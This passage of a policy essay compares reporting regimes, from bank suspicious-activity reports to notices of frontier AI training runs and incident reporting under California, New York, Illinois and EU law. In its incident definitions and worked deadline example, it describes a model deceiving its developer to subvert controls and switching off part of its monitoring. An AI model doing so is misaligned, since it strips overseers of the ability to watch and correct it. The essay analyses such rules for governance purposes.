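With the highest fine, the government is no better at finding criminals than it would be with no reports, and the bank has paid for the monitoring and paperwork. Takáts also reaches the odd conclusion that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the government investigates harder in response, it is more likely to catch the bank for a missed report, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive to report.

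He suggests three remedies: lower fines, a period without fines for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $60 fee would double the cost of a report, and the bank would not start reporting everything until the fine reached $984,000. The fee makes sense in the model because each weak report makes all the others less useful. In practice it would also discourage some good reports, so a regulator that wants to hear about near misses would have particular reason to avoid it.

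The evidence for the model is suggestive. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. After 2001, annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 45,000 a year, more than twice the earlier increase, while federal money laundering prosecutions fell from their 1999 peak. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and Takáts had no comparison group.

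*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used better data to compare Italian banks before and after inspections. It found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to poor reports. Pressure from a regulator can therefore improve detection as well as encourage defensive filing. Takáts's model allows for both, since raising a very low fine in the model improves the reports.

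### How useful 4.8 million reports are

American firms filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed just over half of those.

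Investigators do struggle with the volume. In large districts, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) download thousands of SARs a month. One of them warned in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* that "if everything is important, then nothing is important." But Takáts assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. A real SAR also describes the suspicion in words, and investigators can search for it years later.

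FinCEN's figures suggest that this second use is more common. Reports of all kinds prompted only 11.7 percent of the investigations that the IRS criminal division opened in fiscal 2025, but 88.6 percent of its new cases had at least one report on file about the main subject. The second figure doesn't prove that those reports helped. Still, a report can be valuable as a record even if it is nearly useless as an alarm, so a regulator should decide which it wants before setting a short deadline.

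The cash reports are a clearer case of waste. Congress's audit office found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, and adjusting it would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports in each year since 2014. Rising prices have pushed more transactions over the fixed threshold, and banks have no choice about reporting them, so the excess isn't due to overcautious filing.

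### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

FinCEN and the bank supervisors began with guidance in October 2025, telling banks that a transaction close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. Banks also need not document a decision not to file, or carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as requiring such reviews. The guidance changed no legal duty, but it slightly reduced the burden of not filing, which Takáts's model implies regulators should do.

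In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a wider change to the AML/CFT programmes banks must run. Supervisors would judge whether a programme is effective and directs resources to the greatest risks. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN accepts that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction. The proposal would not change the rules on SARs or cash reports, as Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) points out, and would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued the final version. It was still a proposal in late October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

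The thresholds may change separately. A Senate bill from October 2025 would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 (MLex, *US Senate Republicans propose raising Bank Secrecy Act reporting thresholds*, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Higher thresholds would certainly reduce cash reports but would do less to reduce defensive SARs, because a bank worried about a fine would still report doubtful transactions above the new limit.

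A less noticed change addresses the fear of fines more directly. When supervisors find that a bank has missed suspicious activity, they may order it to search old transactions for more. The OCC's revised manuals generally limit these searches to one year, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). This lowers the cost of a missed report, but fines can still be severe. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank.

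### Protecting people who report

Lower fines reduce the pressure to report too much. A safe harbour, which protects a firm or person from some legal consequences, can encourage those who report too little to report more. The best-known example is in aviation.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach to the airport and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme for near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

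NASA removes the names of people and companies before it shares a report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot:

- sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
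- has no other FAA violation in the past five years.

The main objection is that pilots may take less care if they can escape punishment by filling in a form. The conditions address much of this concern. They exclude recklessness and accidents, and the five-year rule means that a pilot can rely on the protection only occasionally. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to avoid crashing. Under this arrangement, however, the FAA can't use the reports to find dangerous pilots, and because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often an error happens.

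Companies have a weaker claim to the same protection. They may profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people, and if reporting removed the penalty, they could keep taking the risk and file a report to protect themselves. When New York's financial regulator revised its cybersecurity rules, commenters asked for a safe harbour for firms that admitted in their annual filings that they had not complied. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2023) own comments, the regulator replied that such admissions might reveal very serious flaws, and that protection could encourage many firms to file them simply to avoid enforcement. A safe harbour can therefore cause the over-reporting that lower fines are meant to prevent.

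The Chamber had a stronger argument about the trigger. The regulator's draft would have required firms to give notice whenever an intruder gained access to a privileged account, even if no harm followed. The Chamber warned that so many notices would make each one less useful. The final rule left that trigger out.

A narrower safe harbour can protect the report while leaving the firm responsible for what it did. CIRCIA, the federal cyber-incident law, bars lawsuits based solely on the filing of a required report and keeps the report out of evidence in court. A customer can still sue over the attack using facts obtained elsewhere. These protections give a company less reason to delay while its lawyers edit the notice, but they don't reward poor security. An employee who reports a near miss needs a different protection, because the employer can retaliate even when the regulator has promised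 not to penalise the employee.

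## Notice before a large training run

A developer that gives notice of a training run only has to describe its own plans, which it normally makes well in advance because it has to reserve chips. Anthropic, for example, could postpone its next generation of training from November to January only because it had already set a start date.

Notice at this stage reaches the government before the model exists. Officials can ask what the developer intends to build and check how it will protect the weights, and testers can prepare evaluations in advance. After the run, someone could steal the finished weights, and the developer's staff may already be using the model.

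Kolt and colleagues suggest that a report on upcoming training should describe the model's architecture, the computing power, the data and how the developer filters it, and the training objectives, such as the rewards used to reinforce behaviour. The recipient of the report can stop the run only if another law gives it that power.

### The American order and its quarterly form

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report:

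- ongoing or planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues observed in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that these requirements applied to systems more advanced than any that existed then, so at first the question about planned training mattered more than the questions about finished models.

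The order also gave the government ways to check what developers told it. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. An official who knew of such a cluster but had heard of no training run could at least ask the owner how it was being used. The Commerce Department was also to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

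Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under the proposal, a company would email the department by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15 if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answer and seven days to answer any further questions.

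This was a calendar-based report on future training runs. It was due every quarter and covered the next six months, so a run planned far enough ahead would appear in two successive notices. The first would arrive three to six months before the run started, which is ample time to prepare tests.

Quarterly reporting might not give advance notice of a run planned late. Suppose a company settles its plans 30 days before it starts. In about two-thirds of cases, no filing date falls within those 30 days, so the first notice arrives after the run has begun. A duty to give 60 days' notice of every run would close this gap, but unlike the quarterly form, it would make the company wait 60 days before starting.

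Commerce also wanted nil returns from companies that had notified it of a run. A company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing. A company that had never reported a run would not have had to file anything, so the department could not have told whether that company had no plans for a run or had overlooked the rule. The cluster reports would have helped, because few companies own enough chips for such a run.

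### What followed the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the instruction that Commerce's rule was meant to carry out, and Commerce had not finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November 2024.

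Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), deals with a later stage, shortly before a model's release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Officials were to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Developers may consult the government about a model still under development, but the order does not require them to.

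An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on May 21 after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models. Several developers had already made voluntary agreements to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, see models before release. The administration announced the agreements on May 5, according to an EY client alert.

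Government access that begins 30 days before release can still come late. Suppose Anthropic had first shared Mythos Preview with trusted partners on April 7, 2026, the day it announced the model. Under the framework, government access could have begun on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic started using an early version internally. Officials would have had a month to test the model, which is better than learning about it from the news, but no say in how Anthropic prepared to guard it.

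The federal government has therefore stopped requiring developers to answer questions about planned training, and instead examines finished models when developers volunteer them. California and New York require reports when a developer releases a model, which is also after training. Companies have not filled the gap themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared developers' commitments in late 2025, and none of those it listed covered a planned training run. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said they would notify or aim to inform government when a model reached certain levels of capability or risk, and the institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

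### The European two-week rule

The European Union does require early notice. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* reproduces the notice rule, under which the developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the Act as of July 27, 2026, after that summer's amendments, still has the two-week limit.

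The second half of that clause makes the duty close to advance notice. The Act's preamble, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, says that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A developer that has reserved enough chips for long enough knows how much compute the training will use in total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, the notice may therefore be due before training is complete.

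If a developer settles its plan 60 days before a training run and knows then that the run will exceed 10^25 operations, its notice is due at least 46 days before the start. If it could wait until the model had passed the threshold, the notice would come two weeks into the run or later. Enforcing the clause depends on the Commission's ability to show when the developer knew, and a developer might say that its plans were provisional until just before the run. The Commission could usually use a chip reservation, a budget or a board minute as evidence of the date.

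The notice must contain the developer's estimate of the computation and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025). The European Commission (2025) devotes an annex of its guidelines to training compute. There are two common ways to estimate the figure before a run:

- **From the hardware:** multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed the developer expects to achieve, and by the length of the run in seconds.
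- **From the model:** multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. This is a rule of thumb for models of the standard design.

For example, training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. A regulator that receives both estimates can compare them. If the developer has reserved three times as many chips as the model seems to need, the regulator can ask why.

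A developer can dispute the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but it must make the case itself and still send the notice. If it doesn't send the notice, the Commission may designate the model on its own initiative after learning of it. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

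The rules apply to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. A developer that trained a model only for internal use might argue that it owed no notice because it did not plan to put the model on the market. Article 52 may therefore not cover some of the internal models that a regulator would most like to know about.

### How quickly a run passes the thresholds

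Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that the developer achieves 40 percent of the peak. (Chips spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another.) The cluster performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At this speed, 10^25 operations take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, 28.9 days. The cluster's peak of 10^20 operations a second equals the threshold at which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster, so its drafters had this kind of machine in mind.

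| Chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

An ordinary quarterly report is far too slow to give notice before a large training run. If the 100,000-chip run began on January 1, it would pass 10^26 operations on January 29, but a report on the Call Report's timetable could arrive as late as April 30, 91 days afterwards. The forward-looking version that Commerce proposed could also come too late. If a company decided on April 20, just after the April filing, to start the run on May 1, it would pass 10^26 operations on May 29, and its next notice would not be due until July 15, 47 days later.

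The response deadline would also have been a problem, because the Commerce proposal gave companies 30 days to answer the department's questions, slightly longer than the whole run. If the department learned of the run on the day it began and sent questions that afternoon, the company could finish training before it had to reply, so the rule would have worked only if the first notice came months ahead.

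Notice given after a training run crosses a compute threshold becomes less useful as clusters grow. If a developer with a million chips waited until it had passed 10^25 operations, then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, it would have performed almost 5 × 10^26 operations by then. The 100,000-chip cluster would pass the lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, in 42 minutes. A regulator that wants time to prepare therefore has to ask developers about their planned runs before training starts.

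A training run can also cross the threshold when the developer's plan did not. A developer that expects 40 percent utilisation and books the 100,000 chips for 25 days will calculate 8.6 × 10^25 operations and conclude that it owes no report under a 10^26 rule. If its engineers reach 50 percent, the run will end at 1.08 × 10^26. One remedy is to require notice of any plan that comes within, say, a third of the threshold, so that a developer that made an honest estimate doesn't breach the rule by using its chips more efficiently than expected.

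### Computation as a trigger

Computation is a useful trigger because a company can calculate it before the run, when there is no model to test, and because the threshold exempts nearly all companies. The Commerce Department expected its proposal to cover between zero and 15 companies.

But a large run can produce a mediocre model, and better methods or data can produce a dangerous one with much less computation. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological data. Omaar (2024) objected to the proposal's use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The objection is stronger against a rule that imposes costly safeguards than against one that requires an email. A company wastes only a few hours if the threshold catches a harmless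 model. If it misses a dangerous one, the government is no worse off than without the rule, except that officials may assume that no notice means no danger.

Deciding which computation to count is harder. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, a stage called pre-training, and then often applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10^25. Biden's order counted the computation used to train a model, a total of 1.2 × 10^26 in this case. The Commerce proposal instead covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26. It defined training to include both stages but did not say whether to add them together. A company that treated them as two runs could have argued that neither was reportable.

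The EU avoids this problem by counting cumulative computation. The total can keep rising as long as the developer improves the model, perhaps long after release, so a model that started below the threshold may cross it during an update that nobody thought of as a new training run. The developer has to keep a running total for each model, as a bank keeps daily balances to calculate the averages in its Call Report.

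Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, raises a different difficulty because the smaller model can inherit much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. If a developer distils a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into one that needs only 5 × 10^24, the second run falls below both thresholds. The European guidelines also count the original model's computation, at least when deciding whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). This works well when one company owns both models, but an outsider that distils a competitor's model may not know how much computation went into it.

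The guidelines suggest that a company modifying somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. If the original model took 10^26 operations to train, a company could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify it and stay below the suggested limit of 3.3 × 10^25, even though that is three times the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still take a different view of a modification that made the model much more dangerous.

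A training threshold does not count computation used at inference. Inference is the use of a finished model, and many models give better answers when they spend longer on a problem. A developer can get better results from a model by letting it work for hours instead of seconds, or by running many copies at once, without changing its weights. This involves no training run, so no notice is due. The European Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including the results of capability tests, the number of users and the tools the model can operate, but only once the model exists. The Commission is still working on the classification. Its research centre has published an outside study of the subject, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

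These difficulties weaken the case for using computation to measure danger more than the case for using it to trigger a first notice. The largest pre-training runs still require a great many chips and a plan. But because developers also use reinforcement learning and distillation, a single notice at the start describes less of a model's development than it may appear to.

### Notices during the run

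A regulator could follow a model's later development by requiring further notices at fixed points. A developer might notify the regulator at the planning stage and again when the run is a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. In the 29-day example, the notices during the run would arrive about a week apart. For each of these, the developer could test a saved copy of the unfinished model and report the results, so the regulator would have some evidence before the run ends.

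Fractions of a run are easier to manipulate than absolute amounts because the developer sets the planned total. If it plans a run of 10^26 operations and then continues to twice that, the notice it sent at three-quarters of the plan will have come before the run's halfway point. A rule could instead require an update each time a model's cumulative total doubles, starting from 10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip cluster would reach the first threshold after 2.9 days and the next four after 5.8, 11.6, 23 and 46 days. Notices would become less frequent as the run went on, and reinforcement learning would count toward the next one even if the developer called it a separate run.

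Another proposal, similar to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's voluntary commitments, would require notice when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability. This would cover distilled models and improvements from longer inference, which a count of training operations misses, but it would also give developers a reason to test less. The law could counter that incentive by requiring tests at fixed levels of computation and a report whatever the result.

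Early tests can understate what the finished model can do, because a model halfway through pre-training has had no reinforcement learning and may fail at tasks it will later do easily. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a reassuring result at 5 × 10^25 operations as a forecast. Extra tests also take engineers' time during the busiest part of a project.

### Secrecy and burden

A planned training run is among a developer's most valuable secrets. A competitor that learned the run's date, size and methods could adjust its own plans, and a foreign intelligence service would know when and where to look for new weights. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Yet its proposal had companies send the first notice by ordinary email, which would have told anyone who intercepted it that a run above 10^26 operations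 was planned.

The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the Commerce proposal, forbids the government to publish what companies submit unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The rule could also limit each notice to a planned date, an estimate of the computation and a contact's name. That would be enough to start a conversation, and the developer could describe its architecture and data later, in person or on a secure system. Because several developers are now listed companies, officials would also need rules against trading on what they read. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its postponement, so an official who had read a confidential notice of that decision beforehand could have profited by buying shares.

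The burden on companies looks small. Commerce estimated that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its form. If 15 companies split those hours equally, each would spend about 333, roughly what the median company in Nasdaq's survey spent on reporting for a single quarter. More companies would have to report as chips became cheaper, but Biden's order required Commerce to keep updating the threshold, which could have held the number down.

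Developers may worry more that notice will turn into permission. If officials can ask questions, a cautious company may feel that it shouldn't start until they are satisfied, and a slow department could then delay a run without any legal power to do so. The fate of the 90-day draft in May 2026 suggests that policymakers in Washington take this worry seriously even when the arrangement is voluntary. A notice rule can address it by stating that the developer may start on its planned date whether or not the government has replied. Officials would lose some leverage but would still have time to prepare.

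Whether regulators could use that time depends on their expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urge governments to build up their capacity. Notices before training would be an easy place to start because there would be few of them. FinCEN receives about 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day, while Commerce expected to hear from at most 15 companies a quarter. A small team of specialists could read every notice and telephone the sender.

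## Incident reports and periodic summaries in AI law

Regulators depend on incident reports and periodic summaries to learn how a finished model behaves, because a notice about a planned training run contains no evidence of that. Four laws require frontier developers to provide these reports and summaries. The European Union's law has applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

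The three state laws have nearly the same wording. Each applies to frontier developers, which include any company that has started a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing its work into separate runs. Developers of any size must report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

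### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- **Interference with the weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
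- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

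These conditions exclude some very large harms. Suppose criminals direct a model step by step through an attack that shuts down hospital computers and costs $2 billion. Because people supervised the model throughout, the attack is not a critical safety incident unless someone also lost control of the model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, criticises this gap and points out that a model could also contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without causing them in a "single incident".

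Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because a developer that had to report every test that elicited deception would have a reason to run fewer tests. The exception is also narrow, so a developer must still report a model that deceives it during an unrelated test of programming skills if the behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

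### California's 15 days and quarterly summaries

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the confidential portal that both developers and members of the public use to file reports.

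A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so, or ever to explain the cause. The California office could therefore receive one paragraph about a serious failure and nothing further. A drug company also has 15 days to make its first report, but it must then investigate and send in significant new information.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer discovers that a customer has used its model to design a pathogen and plans to release it next week, SB 53 does not require a call to the police, because the plan has not yet harmed anybody and the model has not deceived the developer. Most developers would surely call anyway.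 LawAI similarly concludes that, outside the deception category, some harm will probably have to occur before the 24 hours begin.

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its own models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. Delaney and colleagues wanted a quarterly report to catch small changes that add up. SB 53 provides the timetable for such a report but specifies almost nothing about its content.

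SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that made none during the quarter seems to have nothing to summarise, and the law doesn't require it to say so. The developer must, however, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. If the framework commits the developer to quarterly assessments, skipping one is a violation. If it requires assessments only before major changes, a quarter without such changes may produce no summary, and the office can't tell whether the developer found no danger or did not look.

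Incident reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering risks to security and trade secrets. The public gets an annual report, due from January 1, 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may find it hard to describe an incident in useful detail without revealing whose model was involved.

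California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its instructions do not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which seems at least as likely to need revision. LawAI's more basic concern is that the Office of Emergency Services, after reading a report, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

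### New York's 72 hours

New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced it with one much closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a critical safety incident the same way California does, but the reporting period is much shorter and starts differently.

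Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The words about reasonable belief would be pointless if a developer could wait for its own determination. National Law Review advises companies to consider whether they have reached a reasonable belief while still investigating, and to record when they learned the relevant facts.

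Suppose engineers find on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has switched off part of its monitoring outside a test. By Thursday, March 4, they have enough evidence to believe that it did so deceptively and that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A committee confirms this on Monday, March 15. New York's deadline is Sunday, March 7, or March 18 on the more lenient reading. California's deadline depends on what "discovering" an incident means. The report is due on March 16 if the developer discovered the incident on March 1, or on March 30 if it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it.

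New York has the same 24-hour reporting duty as California for imminent danger. According to Infobae, the regulator states on its website that a call to the police does not replace the 72-hour report. California's statute doesn't expressly settle this point.

The report goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already gives banks and insurers 72 hours to report serious cyber incidents, but their period starts when the firm itself determines that an incident has occurred. An AI developer therefore has less freedom to delay the start of the period than a bank with the same regulator. After reporting, however, the bank must keep the department informed, while the developer may amend its report but does not have to.

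Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months. The Act sets no deadline for filing after each period ends. In its guidance, the department asks for the summary within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, the same timetable as for the Call Report. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due on April 30. A developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas in California it can set one itself.

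New York also keeps a register. A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that lists its owners and contacts, and it must renew the statement every two years. The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026. Officials can't interpret a lack of reports unless they know which companies the law covers, and that is hard to work out without a register because developers seldom publish how much computation they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large.

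A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help DIGIT with technical questions. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help review the developers' frameworks. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act, which gives New York a regular opportunity to revise its triggers.

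As in California, reports to DIGIT are confidential, but DIGIT may share them with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. Sharing would be especially useful for the quarterly summaries, because a state without its own law has no other way to obtain them.

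### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the four kinds of critical safety incident and the 24-hour duty. The 72-hour period starts only when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so the developer can't argue that its own determination starts the period. In the monitoring example, the Illinois report is due on March 7.

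A developer must send the incident report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The agency can start an emergency response while the Attorney General considers whether the developer broke the law. The developer must also send the agency a summary of internal-use risk every quarter, unless the agency agrees to another schedule. The agency will start publishing an annual report in January 2029.

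From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and must describe any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, release reports and quarterly summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not directly check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. But the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor does check whether the developer followed it. An auditor who finds that staff ignored the procedure for recognising incidents has good reason to doubt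 that none occurred in a year without reports. None of the other laws gives the regulator this kind of evidence about a lack of reports.

Only the framework and audit duties in Illinois take effect as late as 2028. During 2027, a large developer will have to submit incident reports, quarterly summaries and reports on new models to the state. The new-model reports must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. This should cause little trouble, since California already requires one.

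Illinois and New York cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. California caps them at $1 million per violation. These sums are small compared with a large developer's revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit from the Attorney General may worry the developer more than the fine.

All three states may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of their own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

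### Europe sets the deadline by type of harm

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the same models that require notice under Article 52. It requires these developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

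"Without undue delay" leaves room for argument, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the first report:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

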